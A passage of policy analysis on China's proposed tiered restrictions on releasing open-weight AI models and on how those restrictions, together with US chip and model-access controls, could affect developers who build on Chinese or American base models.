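China could do more than any Western ban to reduce the use of its models abroad, simply by not publishing the next ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe growing support for the idea among Chinese legal scholars and in state media. At a court roundtable in May 2026, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three tiers:

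| Type of technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file with a regulator and can release it |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core to national security | No open release in principle, or only within strict limits |

The restrictions were not law in August, when Cheung and Wang wrote, but China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In November, the House committees still described the restrictions as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

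Other signs suggest that Chinese developers will keep releasing open models. In July President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Within days Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed for months, said it would again publish the weights of a flagship model. China also has practical reasons to continue. Open weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, and let the Chinese government and army run models offline. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power, which makes it hard to serve the world from Chinese data centres.

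A tiered system would affect developers who build on large models far more than those who build on small ones. Cursor and Harvey build on very large Kimi models, the kind most likely to need a security assessment. Most derivatives use small Qwen models, which would probably remain in the least restricted tier. Alibaba could keep its best model in China and still publish small models distilled from it.

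If open releases stopped, developers would keep the weights they already had, but those weights would become outdated. A developer whose base is four months behind the best closed models when releases stop would be 16 months behind a year later, unless it found another open base. Switching is fairly easy for a company like Harvey, which can reuse its 1,750 legal assignments to train a different model, though it has to test everything again. It is harder for Cursor, which did a great deal of extra training. Some Southeast Asian projects have reduced the risk by using both Chinese and American bases.

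American policy could also slow the supply of Chinese open models. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that want advanced American chips have needed a licence if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centres are in a third country (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). American labs are making it harder to distil their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Chinese developers might then produce weaker models, though a chip shortage could push them to publish more.

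Developers who switch to a closed American model face the same risk, and could lose access more suddenly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, Khawam writes, so it turned both models off for customers worldwide.
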